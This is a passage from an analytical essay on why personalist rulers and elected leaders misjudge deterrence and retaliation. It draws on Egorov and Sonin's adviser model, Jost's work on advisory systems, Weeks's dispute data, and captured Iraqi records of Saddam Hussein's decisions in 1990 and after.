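The model explains why a dictator's advisers get worse much better than it explains why deterrence would fail. When the ruler in the example replaces an adviser of accuracy 0.85 with one of 0.80, his chance of falling drops from 12.8 to 12.1 percent, while his chance of playing safe for no reason rises from 7.1 to 10.5 percent. He makes more mistakes overall, but only because he is needlessly cautious more often.

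This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because a ruler who puts more weight on survival, with everything else the same, won't pick an adviser who makes him less likely to survive. It is therefore hard to reconcile with Egorov and Sonin's remark that less competent subordinates ultimately make a fatal policy mistake more likely. The best support for their remark is in the column for honest misses, which rise from 4.5 to 6 percent. Egorov and Sonin attribute their historical examples, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to Putin's invasion of Ukraine, to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, not to treason. In a foreign crisis, an adviser may have no rival to defect to. All the danger then comes from honest misses, which increase as advisers get worse. But false alarms also increase, from 10.5 to 14 percent in the example when nobody has a motive to lie.

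When the stakes are high enough, the ruler ignores all advice. With the example's numbers, he does best to choose the safe policy every time if doing so means giving up less than about 17 percent of the stakes. This is the ruler Waltz had in mind, but Egorov and Sonin don't dwell on him because they analyze only cases in which advice is worth having.

Even bad advice need not mislead a ruler who knows how bad it is. Suppose an attack would be fatal to him with probability q = 0.9, and an adviser of accuracy 0.80 honestly sees no danger. The danger is still 69 percent likely, because the adviser misses real danger more often than an attack is truly safe. A ruler who remembers both the general danger and the adviser's limits will not attack. So anyone who predicts that deterrence will fail must also explain why rulers forget these things, or why their errors tend towards overconfidence.

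### Which way the errors run

Flattery is an obvious reason a ruler might underestimate risk. Egorov and Sonin's model leaves out the fear of bringing bad news, because its adviser loses nothing by honestly reporting danger. We can add this fear by having the ruler withhold the whole wage of anyone who warns him, even if the warning is true. The adviser of accuracy 0.80 then hides 56 percent of the dangers he sees, up from 25 percent. The ruler's chance of falling rises from 12.1 to 19.4 percent, and his chance of needless caution drops from 10.5 to 6.2 percent. Punishing bad news therefore tilts the errors towards risk, which incompetence alone did not do.

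But it does so only while the ruler keeps believing his adviser. If the safe policy means giving up 28 percent of the stakes, he still does best to follow the advice, even though it is poor. If it means giving up 18 percent, a ruler who understood how his own temper had distorted the reports would ignore the reassurance and choose the safe policy.

Flattery also depends on the ruler's mood. Courtiers who want to please him will tell him that he will win if he is eager for war, or that people are plotting against him if he is frightened. McDermott thinks that personalist rulers tend towards paranoia, so courts that feed a ruler's fears may be common. A ruler in such a court might fear retaliation more than he should, or he might attack because he fears doing nothing even more. The political scientist John Harden says only that with narcissistic leaders surrounded by sycophants, "there is no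 telling which direction they will go".

The direction of a ruler's error is clearer once he has a plan. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take and what they will cost, a bias called the planning fallacy. McDermott cites experiments in which people did not make this mistake about other people's projects. A ruler who plans a quick war is therefore likely to be too hopeful, and an outsider could often tell him so. If everyone around him agrees with the plan, he stays too hopeful. McDermott sees this in Putin's expectation that the war in Ukraine would last three days.

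New weapons make the problem worse. McDermott argues that people tend to be overconfident when nobody knows how a technology will perform, and that a personalist regime may have no one who both understands its risks and dares to explain them. Her example of overselling, however, comes from the United States, where military officials and contractors were overconfident about the V-22 Osprey aircraft before crashes that killed more than sixty people. Promoters oversell their inventions under every kind of government, so the danger depends on whether anyone with authority can doubt them.

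Past success could explain why a ruler fails to discount what he hears. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland although his senior generals feared how France would respond, and France did nothing. He could reasonably have concluded that his generals worried too much. After a few such episodes, a ruler may dismiss every warning as excessive worry. McDermott, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Rosen, argues that exaggerated confidence helps tyrants gain power and that they then trust their instincts even against the evidence. The same confidence would lead them to neglect how often attempts like theirs have failed, which is the information that would protect them from a weak adviser.

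Some experimental evidence links confidence to aggression. In a study of simulated war games by Dominic Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, players who were more overconfident about winning were more likely to attack, especially if they were men. The players did not command real armies or risk their lives, and the experiment doesn't show that dictators are more overconfident than presidents. But in other experiments that McDermott cites, people overestimated how well they had done on difficult tasks and still thought that others had done better. A ruler who believed both things might overrate his army and still expect to lose.

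Gilli and Li describe a biological version of the argument, the "winner effect", in which repeated victories release testosterone and dopamine and gradually change a leader's behaviour. He becomes more self-centred, lonelier and more paranoid, so his errors need not all come from overconfidence.

Long-serving dictators do seem to govern worse over time, as one would expect if success and flattery spoiled their judgment. Gilli and Li cite evidence that long-serving rulers find it harder to carry out sound economic policies, and give as examples the Shah of Iran, Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. But they explain the decline without any error by the ruler. In their model, a bad ruler behaves well at first so that the insiders who could remove him will think he is a good one. Once they know he is bad, he gains nothing by pretending, so his policies get worse even though his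 information may be as good as ever. The evidence is also about economic management, which is at best an indirect guide to how a ruler judges a threat of retaliation.

Egorov and Sonin's list of disastrous wars cannot show how often dictators err towards risk, because it leaves out the cases where no conflict broke out. Achen and Snidal criticised crisis studies for the same omission. Egorov and Sonin also acknowledge that one can find reasons why each decision looked sensible at the time. Argentina's junta, for instance, had some grounds for expecting a muted British response when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

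The last possible explanation is selection, since risk-takers are more likely to become dictators. Suppose that 100 officers would each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a coup. Fifty of them judge the odds correctly and don't try. The other fifty think they have a 50 percent chance and try, and five succeed. All five new rulers come from the group that overestimated its chances, and each now has a success that seems to confirm his judgment. Selection could therefore produce overconfident rulers even without flattery.

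The argument works best for men who took power by force, as Idi Amin did in 1971. Kim Jong Un inherited his position and Boris Yeltsin chose Putin as his successor, so neither had to stake his life on a coup, though Putin has taken large risks since. Rulers who keep taking long shots after winning power also probably fall early, so those who last are likely to be more cautious.

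## The case that advisory institutions matter more than the type of regime

Elected leaders also take gambles that are unlikely to succeed. In 1961 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, began placing military outposts on land that China also claimed. He thought China was unlikely to retaliate, although his defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts. China defeated India in a border war in 1962. Nobody in India had to fear execution for disagreeing with Nehru. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024) uses this case and others to argue that leaders in both democracies and dictatorships often misjudge conflicts because of how they organise the advice they get from diplomats, soldiers and spies.

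In Jost's theory, a leader trades good information against political safety. Well-informed officials with access to him can correct his mistakes, but they can also leak to newspapers, help his rivals or, in some countries, organise a coup. This differs from the loyalty-competence trade-off, which is about whom to appoint. Jost studies the rules for whoever holds the posts, such as who attends meetings and who may read whose reports.

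### How agencies correct one another

Jost calls an advisory system integrated when the leader can easily draw on what the agencies know and the agencies can see and challenge each other's reports. Suppose the ruler considering an attack on his neighbour's power grid had such a system. If the weapons chief wanted to promise that no one would respond, he would have to do so in front of the foreign minister, whose diplomats have heard the neighbour's ally say it would. Knowing that someone would check his claim, he might not make it.

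In a siloed system, both men still brief the ruler, but separately, and neither sees the other's report. The ruler gets plenty of information but has to find the contradictions himself. In a fragmented system, he decides with a few confidants, and the foreign minister struggles to reach him at all. The damage grows over time, because diplomats nobody consults have little reason to find out what the ally would do. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro (2025) also mentions a "dictatorial" type in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, but Jost spends little time on it because it is so rare.

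In the book's *Introduction*, Jost says that leaders tend to choose an integrated system only when they do not feel threatened by their officials. A leader who does feel threatened usually prefers a siloed system if his main problems are abroad, since he still needs some expert advice on them, and a fragmented one if his survival depends on domestic matters. A serious foreign threat therefore gives a suspicious ruler a reason to keep listening to his agencies, which helps deterrence, but he will probably keep them apart, so one agency's false claim can still go unchallenged. A ruler focused on purging enemies at home may barely hear about the threat.

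The theory, like Egorov and Sonin's model, has to explain why a leader would believe advice he has reason to distrust. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says people enjoy hearing good news about themselves and don't discount it properly. A bad advisory system therefore does the most harm to a leader who is already inclined to believe what he hears.

### Failed crises in 152 countries

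Jost coded the advisory systems of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with how those countries fared in the international crises they started. By his count, states have failed to achieve their core strategic objectives in over half of the crises they started since the Second World War. States with integrated advisory systems were less likely to start a crisis that failed in this sense than states with siloed or fragmented ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it could be large or small.

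According to *Introduction*, nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their advisory system enough to move it from one type to another. Most of these leaders did so years after taking office, and over a third of them did so more than once. Many changes therefore happened while the leader and the regime stayed the same, which helps separate the effects of the advisory system from those of the regime and the leader.

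Failure is an imperfect sign of misjudgment, though. A leader who correctly gives himself a 40 percent chance of success, and thinks the prize is worth the risk, will fail six times out of ten without misjudging anything. A decision based on badly mistaken beliefs can also succeed, so Jost told ChinaTalk that historians should not judge single decisions by how they turned out. He recommends looking for patterns over time.

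Poor information may not be the only cause of this pattern. Leaders who fear their own officials are the ones who break up their advisory systems, and they may also gamble more because they are insecure, so some of their extra failures may come from desperation rather than ignorance. Mastro notes that Jost also found that U.S. allies are more likely to have integrated systems. Some of these allies may do better in crises because of American support rather than better advice.

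### China under Mao and Deng

Two crises under Mao Zedong come closest to holding the ruler and the regime constant. In the spring of 1962, during the economic disaster of the Great Leap Forward, Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan began preparing to invade the mainland, and Chinese intelligence noticed early. Mao called in the party leadership, the army and the foreign ministry, who discussed the danger fairly candidly. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. They asked the Americans about this through an ambassadors' channel in Warsaw and received a clear answer, which President Kennedy had personally approved. Mao mobilised the army in public but did not attack, although he had used force over Taiwan in the 1950s.

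By 1969 Mao had wrecked this system. He feared that officials would abandon the revolution after his death, so in the Cultural Revolution he purged many of them and made decisions in small, closed groups. Jost told ChinaTalk that officials under these conditions try to guess what the leader believes and look for information that confirms it. If they can't guess, he said, they write something too bland to be punished for.

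After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Mao worried that China might be next. In March 1969 Chinese forces ambushed Soviet troops on the border, and Mao expected Moscow to back off. Instead, the Soviets escalated. By August they had opened a second front further west, and by the autumn they were making veiled nuclear threats. Jost finds nothing in the available Soviet records to suggest that Moscow had been about to attack China before the ambush.

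This case is a problem for Waltz because the prospect of Soviet retaliation did not stop Mao from attacking a nuclear superpower only five years after China's own first nuclear test. But the ambush was limited, and Chinese leaders took the Soviet nuclear threats seriously once they came. They opened border talks in October, and the prospect of retaliation probably helped to prevent a war.

The contrast between 1962 and 1969 is good evidence that the type of regime is not the whole explanation, although other things had also changed. In 1962 Mao was responding to someone else's plan while his country was exhausted, and in 1969 he was acting on his own fear.

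Jost's other main Chinese case is the invasion of Vietnam in February 1979, after Mao's death, when Jost no longer considers the regime personalist. Deng Xiaoping and Hua Guofeng were competing for power, and nobody had repaired the advisory system. China invaded to punish Vietnam for occupying Cambodia and drawing closer to the Soviet Union. Deng had in mind the 1962 war with India, when a short display of force had worked.

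Deng misjudged his own army, which the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged. The debate before the war with Vietnam was shallow, and nobody asked what Vietnam would conclude if the Chinese army performed poorly. Deng seems to have learned the army's true condition around January, mostly through informal channels, because people were afraid to speak candidly in formal meetings. By then he had committed himself to the war. The army reached its objectives slowly and with heavy casualties, and the Vietnamese concluded that they had taught China a lesson.

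Deng also heard a warning from outside China when he visited the United States in January 1979. President Carter discouraged the invasion, both in a small group and in private. He suggested moving troops to the border and mounting limited operations, which might draw Vietnamese forces away from Cambodia with less international backlash. So Deng's officials had not kept every objection from him.

Other historians think Deng had goals that he could achieve even if the army did badly. Xiaoming Zhang argues that Deng wanted the war to expose the army's weakness so that he could reform it. Jost replies that the main evidence for this is a speech from near the end of the war, when Deng had reason to justify what he had done. ChinaTalk's host, drawing on Joseph Torigian, suggests that Deng forced through an unpopular war to show that he was in charge. Jost finds this unlikely because Deng was so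 closely involved in planning the war that a failure would have damaged him. This reply is weaker than the first, because Jost himself argues that Deng expected the war to go well, so the political risk would have looked small to him.

### When the officials are wrong too

In each of Jost's cases, someone in the government had information that might have prevented the mistake. Mastro doubts that information is usually so clear. Officials often have incomplete evidence and interpret it differently. She cites Erik Gartzke's argument that war involves too many variables for any leader or bureaucracy to consider them all. She thinks Jost gives officials too much credit for knowing the answer and wanting to share it. Crises also leave little time, and it isn't obvious which kind of system gathers information fastest or how much is enough.

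Her other main objection is that leaders can misread good intelligence, because they tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Mastro cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders judge an adversary's intentions from vivid personal experience, such as a face-to-face meeting, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are trained to measure, usually military capabilities. A leader and his analysts can therefore look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions even if they talk every day.

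The American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 fits these objections well. In a joint estimate in October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Sharing more information would probably have done little to correct the belief in chemical and biological weapons, because most agencies held it. On the nuclear question, the State Department's intelligence bureau had recorded its dissent in the estimate, and the government still went to war.

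*The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the Iraq War as an example of how advisers shape policy through expertise, credibility and strategic manoeuvring. This qualifies the case for giving advisers more access, because access also helps a persuasive adviser who is wrong, unless the others can show where he has gone wrong.

Jost accepts some of this in *Introduction*, where he calls uncertainty a fact of life in international politics and claims only that some advisory systems make it worse than it has to be. That defence is reasonable, but it limits what his theory can explain. Better institutions would have helped Mao in 1969, but they would have helped much less in cases where nobody in the government knew the truth.

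### Insulated leaders in democracies

Lyndon Johnson inherited a reasonably good advisory system when he became US president in 1963, and he deliberately weakened it. He cared most about civil rights and his social programmes, and he feared that officials would leak against him, so he moved the important decisions on Vietnam from the National Security Council to a small Tuesday lunch. Sceptics such as George Ball at the State Department had little influence. Repeated war games had predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but Johnson escalated in 1965. By 1968 he had lost so much support over the war that he did not run again.

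Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, made a similar mistake in 1999, when Pakistani forces seized the Kargil heights in Kashmir. He expected a mild diplomatic response, although his own diplomats knew it would not be mild. Jost describes Pakistan's system as siloed, and Mastro summarises Jost's view that Sharif had no good way to check what the army told him. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, so Kargil also counts against Waltz's claim that the tests brought peace, although the fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted.

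On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases, Arab capitals and Israeli cities, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. A few strikes by cheap drones were enough to persuade insurers and shipping companies that the passage was unsafe. In *Overconfidence Is How Wars Are Lost* (FlaglerLive, March 2026), the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft recounts how the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had dismissed worries about oil by pointing out that prices barely moved during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

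Fiona Hill, who worked on Russia and Europe in the National Security Council during Donald Trump's first term, compares the attack on Iran with Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Drezner's *Ukraine, Iran, and Occam's Razor* quotes her view that both men assumed the enemy state was as centralised around its leaders as their own governments were around them, and so expected it to fall once they removed those leaders. Drezner agrees that both were too insulated from critics, but he prefers the simpler explanation that their earlier uses of force had gone well. Putin had succeeded in Georgia, Crimea and Syria. Trump had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, which drew no large response, and the quick operation against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026.

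The newspaper article that Drezner discusses says that Trump ignored warnings about the strait, which suggests that he heard them but did not believe them, and that insulation was not the whole problem. Insulation may still have made the warnings fewer or weaker. Toft adds that American intelligence on Iran was poor, partly because the United States has had no embassy there since 1979, and that officials missed how far Iran had rebuilt and dispersed its forces. Past success best explains the error about oil, since Wright reasoned directly from the previous war. But two wars that went badly are not enough to settle the general question. That would also require studying leaders who stopped after a similar run of successes.

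Jost's theory gets some support from a warning made in advance. In August 2025 Mastro wrote that Trump seemed to be creating a fragmented system, and that the theory implied a higher risk of miscalculation. Jost was more cautious that year, telling ChinaTalk that it was still early and that Trump had not abolished the National Security Council.

Iran's ability to close the strait failed to deter an elected government, so deterrence can fail without a dictator. The failure also didn't depend on a leader misjudging a threat to his own survival, because closing the strait would not have overthrown the American president.

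### Whether one-man rule still makes things worse

Jessica Weeks's statistics are the best evidence that personalist regimes behave differently. *Strongmen and Straw Men* examines pairs of states in each year from 1946 to 1999 to see which governments started militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. Weeks divides dictatorships into two civilian types (bosses and machines) and two military types (strongmen and juntas). Only machines and juntas have insiders who can punish the leader.

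Bosses and strongmen started more disputes than machines, which started no more than democracies did. Juntas were also more belligerent than machines, so it matters who can restrain a leader as well as whether anyone can. Army officers may be more willing than party officials to approve of force. Weeks's later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), describes dictatorships as differing from one another as much as they differ from democracies. It also argues that personalist rulers do worse in the wars they start and can survive all but the most serious defeats.

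That last finding suggests a reason for their belligerence that does not involve false beliefs. Suppose a party leader and a personal ruler each correctly judges that a border war has an even chance of ending in defeat, and that defeat would remove the party leader 60 percent of the time but the personal ruler only 10 percent of the time. The war then gives the party leader a 30 percent chance of losing power and the personal ruler a 5 percent chance. If each counts losing power as a loss of 100 and the war as a gain of 10, the party leader expects to lose 30 and refrains, while the personal ruler expects to lose 5 and attacks. Even if losing power were 50 percent worse for the personal ruler, he would expect to lose only 7.5 and would still attack.

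Weeks and Jost disagree less than they may seem to, because she asks who starts disputes while he asks who starts crises that fail. Weeks has praised his book for its theory and evidence. Mastro singles out his finding that the advisory system predicts crisis decision-making better than the type of regime does. That finding needs some care, because one-man rule may itself produce the bad advisory system. Jost accepts that autocracy creates more opportunities for such systems, partly because autocrats have to worry about what will happen after they leave office.

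Suppose that governments with fragmented advisory systems fail in 70 percent of crises and those with integrated systems fail in 40 percent, whatever the type of regime. Suppose also that 80 percent of personalist regimes and 30 percent of other regimes have fragmented systems, and that all the rest have integrated ones. A researcher who compared only governments with the same advisory system would find no difference between types of regime. Yet overall, personalist regimes would fail in 64 percent of crises and other regimes in 49 percent. Personalist rule would therefore still be a good reason to expect failure, even though the advisory system was the immediate cause.

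Neither dataset records how a ruler thought others would respond to his actions. Saddam Hussein's 1990 invasion of Kuwait counts as starting a dispute whether he doubted that the United States would fight or expected it to fight and thought he would survive. A failed crisis in Jost's data could likewise result from a leader missing a threat, disbelieving it, or knowingly defying it. Measuring misperception would require records of what rulers expected before they decided, including those who decided against acting, and few regimes leave such records.

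The data also provide little evidence about mass destruction. A militarised dispute can be as minor as a coastguard seizing a foreign fishing boat, and even the wars in these datasets almost never involved weapons of mass destruction. A ruler who starts a border fight every few years may do so because he has learned that border fights rarely threaten him. His record is a poor guide to whether he would release a pathogen, because that could provoke a far more dangerous response.

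### Where the three positions disagree

Waltz thinks that a threat of ruin is too plain for bad advisers to hide. McDermott, like Egorov and Sonin, thinks that a ruler surrounded by sycophants or incompetents can make mistakes that destroy him. Jost's cases do not settle whether rulers also hold false beliefs about their own survival, because Mao in 1969, Deng and Sharif all misjudged limited conflicts. A ruler who missed a clear danger to his own rule, or who recognised one in time despite terrible advisers, would be stronger evidence.

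Researchers also disagree about whether the fault is peculiar to one-man rule. McDermott's argument implies that personalist leaders are especially prone to it, while Jost finds the same pattern under elected prime ministers and presidents. The evidence suggests that it is more common under one-man rule but far from confined to it. If so, it would be a mistake to worry only about Russia and North Korea, though democracies at least have regular ways of removing a leader who keeps getting things wrong.

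How well these arguments apply to AI depends on which past cases AI misuse resembles. Waltz relies on nuclear weapons, whose effects even a badly advised ruler understands. Jost and Weeks mostly study conventional conflicts, in which the attacker's identity is usually obvious. With an AI-assisted attack, the ruler may depend on his experts to tell him both what the weapon will do and whether anyone can trace it, so the comparison with nuclear deterrence is less reassuring. But the conventional cases could overstate how reckless he would be, because a ruler who takes chances in border wars may be much more careful about mass killing.

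The remaining dispute is over whether a leader's advisory system can be repaired. Jost thinks a leader can reduce his errors by making his agencies compete, and leaders change their systems often enough to show that reform is possible. But the leaders who most need reform are often those who most fear their officials. The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model might refuse it for a similar reason, since a more accurate adviser is also easier for a rival to bribe. Waltz thinks nuclear deterrence works without any such reform. Foreign governments can also try to bypass the officials and speak to the ruler directly. Carter did this with Deng, but Deng still invaded Vietnam a few weeks later.

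## What Iraqi records show about Saddam's misjudgments in 1990 and 2003

Saddam Hussein recorded many of his private meetings, and American troops captured the tapes, along with other documents, when they overthrew him in 2003. These records give historians an unusually close view of what a personalist ruler expected before two disasters. In August 1990 he invaded Kuwait, and an American-led Coalition drove his army out early the next year but left him in power. In 2002 and early 2003 he did little to prevent the American invasion that ended his rule and eventually led to his death. The second misjudgment is more worrying for anyone hoping to deter a catastrophic attack, because he misjudged a threat to his own survival.

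### The captured tapes and documents

American troops found tens of millions of pages of Iraqi records and thousands of hours of recordings. Some were in rooms awaiting destruction, and some were buried in a garden. By comparison, historians have only 11 minutes of audio of Hitler in private meetings. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Defense Department, has produced several studies of the material. Kevin Woods, a retired army colonel, led many of them.

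For *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001*, Woods, Palkki and colleagues (2010) read summaries of more than 7,000 audio files and kept about 2,300 in which Saddam played a significant part. About 900 of those dealt with national security, and the published volume contains excerpts from 87. Laila Sabara, the lead translator, also reviewed translations that US agencies had already made for military, intelligence and legal purposes. The editors cut passages they thought unimportant and concede that another team would have chosen differently.

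The records have large gaps. Most of the tapes date from 1983 to 1996 and very few from 2002 or 2003, so what we know of Saddam's last months in power comes mainly from documents, speeches and interviews. He came to suspect that UN weapons inspectors had bugged his palaces, and he increasingly met his advisers elsewhere. He seems to have discussed some of the most sensitive matters with one person at a time. Woods (2008), in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, is not surprised that the archive has no record of the moment Saddam decided to invade Kuwait. The editors of the tapes also found no mention of his meeting with the American ambassador, April Glaspie, a week before the invasion.

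People also did not always say what they believed on tape. Iraqi officials wrote detailed reports that they knew were false, and Saddam had good reason to sound confident in front of his generals. The officers Americans interviewed after the invasion had just lost a war and could blame it on a fallen dictator. The most reliable conclusions are therefore those supported by the tapes, the documents and Saddam's actions together.

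### How information reached Saddam

Saddam analyzed intelligence himself. In The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of a discussion among three specialists, Woods said that Saddam insisted on raw information from his intelligence services and refused their analysis. An officer could send him an agent's report but could not explain what it meant or why the agent might be wrong. Saddam thought he had a gift for analysis. He once reminded his intelligence staff that in the war with Iran he had understood the enemy without hard evidence, by using deduction and some invention.

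Saddam also discouraged senior officers from talking to one another, even to coordinate military operations, and he had informers in every unit. Two generals who each knew half of a problem therefore had no safe way to find that out. This resembles Jost's siloed system, except that Saddam's agencies could not even give him their own conclusions.

Saddam picked some commanders because they were weak. The Special Republican Guard was the only one of his three main ground forces that operated in Baghdad, so its commander was the officer best placed to stage a coup. Former Iraqi generals told Woods that Saddam filled the post on the basis of nepotism, stupidity and cowardice. In *Saddam's Delusions*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a public discussion, Woods's co-author Jim Lacey says the other generals thought the last commander was an idiot and a buffoon. Nobody would have trusted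 such a man with a plot, but he was also in charge of the last defence of the capital.

Officials learned to fake success. James Hoge, who chaired that discussion, recounts how Saddam's son Qusay went to make sure 70 broken trucks were running again. Qusay had them painted and told the drivers to take them across a field, but none moved. He then told the drivers to keep quiet, because he had already told his father the trucks worked. Woods adds that weapons developers received money and cars for reporting progress, whether or not the weapon worked.

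Saddam knew, at least at times, that fear kept bad news from reaching him. On a tape from July 1984, he worries that his subordinates are afraid to pass bad news up the chain of command. In the spring of 1991, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that the inner circle had been too scared to tell him how low the soldiers' morale was. This should have led Saddam to discount good news, as the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model would, but over the next decade he mostly discounted bad news instead.

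### The decision to invade Kuwait

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 owing more than $80 billion, about twice its annual output. Saddam claimed that every dollar off the price of a barrel of oil cost Iraq a billion dollars a year, and he blamed Kuwait for helping to push the price down. Kuwait also wanted Iraq to repay its war loans. In July 1990 Saddam demanded that Kuwait pay $2.4 billion for oil from a disputed field and $12 billion for its part in lowering prices, cancel a $10 billion debt, and grant Iraq a long lease on an island. Kuwait's ruler reportedly dismissed the crisis as temporary.

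Saddam believed that the United States and Israel were behind Kuwait's behaviour. Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, said in 1996 that the leadership had concluded by the end of June 1990 that Washington was organising a conspiracy. April Glaspie, the US ambassador to Iraq, thought Saddam sincerely believed this. The belief was false, but he had some grounds for suspicion. In 1986 he had learned that the Reagan administration was secretly selling arms to Iran while helping Iraq, and Woods and colleagues report that the administration had also shared intelligence with Iran.

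If Saddam really expected the conspiracy to ruin him, he had less to lose by invading. Two days after the invasion, he told Yemen's president that he could not accept Iraq's economic hardship because it would mean failure. In about 1993 he compared Iraq to an army that has stopped at a minefield and must cross quickly before artillery destroys it, but by then he had a defeat to justify. And in 1979, long before the quarrel over oil prices, he had told a colleague that Iraq had to get rid of Kuwait's rulers. So desperation probably explains the timing of the invasion better than its aim.

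He also doubted that Americans would put up with a long fight. In a speech in February 1990 he recalled that the United States had left Lebanon after a bombing killed its marines, and he thought it had shown signs of fatigue since. The historian Amatzia Baram told The Washington Institute that Saddam expected his army to fight the Americans to a standstill in Kuwait and win a favourable ceasefire. In a taped conversation in April 1990, Saddam assured the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq was ready to fight America. Woods points out that he was partly performing for his guests, but the tape suggests that he had at least considered an American war months before he invaded. He may therefore have misjudged America's willingness to keep fighting, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

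Hardly anyone had a chance to tell Saddam he was wrong. A small staff planned the invasion of Kuwait under his supervision, and the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, says he learned of it only afterwards. Ra'ad Hamdani, who commanded a Republican Guard brigade, moved his tanks to the border thinking they were there to frighten Kuwait. He learned the real plan on 20 July, after swearing an oath of secrecy. Baram says Saddam told his leadership council four hours before the troops crossed the border.

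A few days after invading Kuwait, Saddam asked his ministers what they thought of annexing it. The agriculture minister called the conquest more than a miracle. The minister for higher education suggested some research into the legal issues. Saddam had already made the decision without them, so their flattery can't have caused it. In 1990 he misjudged America more because he relied on his own theories and didn't ask his advisers than because they misled him.

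### Whether Washington had tried to deter him

Saddam's invasion of Kuwait is evidence about deterrence only if someone had tried to deter him. American presidents had said since 1980 that they would defend US interests in the Gulf, and Woods and colleagues note that officials gave Iraq several warnings in the months before the invasion. April Glaspie, the US ambassador to Iraq at the time, said afterwards that the US had failed to realise that Saddam was stupid and did not believe its clear and repeated warnings that it would support its vital interests.

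But the warnings did not say what the United States would do if he took Kuwait. On 24 July 1990 a State Department spokeswoman told reporters that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait but would support the self-defence of its friends in the Gulf. The next day Glaspie told Saddam that her government took no position on Arab border disputes and wanted a peaceful settlement. Some critics exaggerated when they later accused her of giving him permission to invade, but Saddam could reasonably have left the meeting without expecting half a million American troops.

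One Iraqi document suggests that Saddam's own officials understood the danger. According to this 2001 summary, which Woods cites, Iraqi military intelligence reported on 25 July 1990 that the United States had declared it would intervene to help Kuwait. If so, Saddam ignored a more explicit warning from his own side than Washington gave him. But the summary is weak evidence, because military intelligence was describing its own role in the war eleven years later.

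The Kuwait decision is therefore weak evidence that deterrence fails against misinformed dictators. The following months were a better test of how Saddam responded to threats. In November 1990, with the Coalition's army already gathering in Saudi Arabia, the UN Security Council authorised force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Saddam prepared for a long air campaign and stayed. He badly misjudged how his army would perform but correctly expected to remain in power. Making a ruler publicly give up land is also generally harder than stopping him from taking it, so this was a harder test than deterrence would have been.

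In October 1994, Qusay told the commanders of the Republican Guard that his father had decided to invade Kuwait again. Their chief said the invasion would be easy, but some of the division commanders cautiously warned Saddam that they could not defeat the Americans. Saddam told them that they were thinking about numbers, while he saw it as a spiritual battle. He reportedly considered jailing the main doubter but instead advised him not to read so much. The United States then rushed troops to Kuwait, and the Iraqi divisions pulled back.

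That looks like a success for deterrence against a man who had just dismissed an accurate warning from his own generals, but Saddam may never have meant to invade. On a tape from the same month, he says he moved the divisions south in the hope of creating a crisis. If he did mean to invade, American troops on the spot persuaded him after his own officers had failed to.

### How Saddam turned 1991 into a victory

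Woods and Stout (2010), in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions*, argue that Saddam's fatal mistake in 2003 grew out of what he had decided to believe about the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the Americans had set out to remove him, and since he was still in power, they had lost. When President George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election, Saddam gave Iraq some of the credit.

For a short time Saddam's officials wrote frankly about the Gulf War. A 1991 Defence Ministry study admitted that the Coalition's air power had vastly outweighed Iraq's air defences. It reported that radar operators had been too frightened of missiles to use their equipment properly, and that pilots had been afraid to fly because the enemy destroyed so many aircraft just after take-off.

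Even in 1991, though, the ministry produced flattering numbers. It estimated that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 Coalition aircraft. The Coalition initially counted 38 lost to enemy action. The ministry explained the missing wreckage by suggesting that the aircraft had crashed in Saudi Arabia or the sea. In 2001 Iraqi officials settled on 70 to 80, which they claimed was a new Coalition figure, and Saddam blamed the difference on a Western media cover-up.

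Later accounts were more uniformly positive. In one study, the ministry boasted that the air force had "rescued" 75 percent of its planes, but that figure left out planes lost to Coalition ground troops and in the uprisings after the war. Iraq had fired missiles at Israel, where they killed two people directly. In 2001 Iraqi military intelligence claimed that the missiles had effectively hit Israel's defence ministry, its main airport and the Dimona nuclear reactor. Woods and Stout think these claims may have started as rumours among Palestinians during the war.

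Accurate accounts were easy to find abroad, and Saddam had his officers read some of them to refute them. In 1994 he gave his commanders the memoirs of the American general Norman Schwarzkopf and the British general Peter de la Billière and ordered them to find the errors and rewrite them. At a conference in November 1995 he scolded officers for relying on the Pentagon's report about the air war. He calculated that the American figures implied about 100,000 missile hits by Apache helicopters, and demanded to know whether anyone had seen that many. He told them to correct the study, because soldiers who read that the enemy was 90 percent accurate would lose heart.

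Saddam seems to have believed his own claims, although that last remark could mean he knew better and was protecting morale, as he had reason to do. Woods and Stout find that he made much the same claims in private as in public, and he later deployed his forces as if they were true. They think years of hearing his subordinates agree with him likely removed whatever doubts he had.

### False reports and motivated bias

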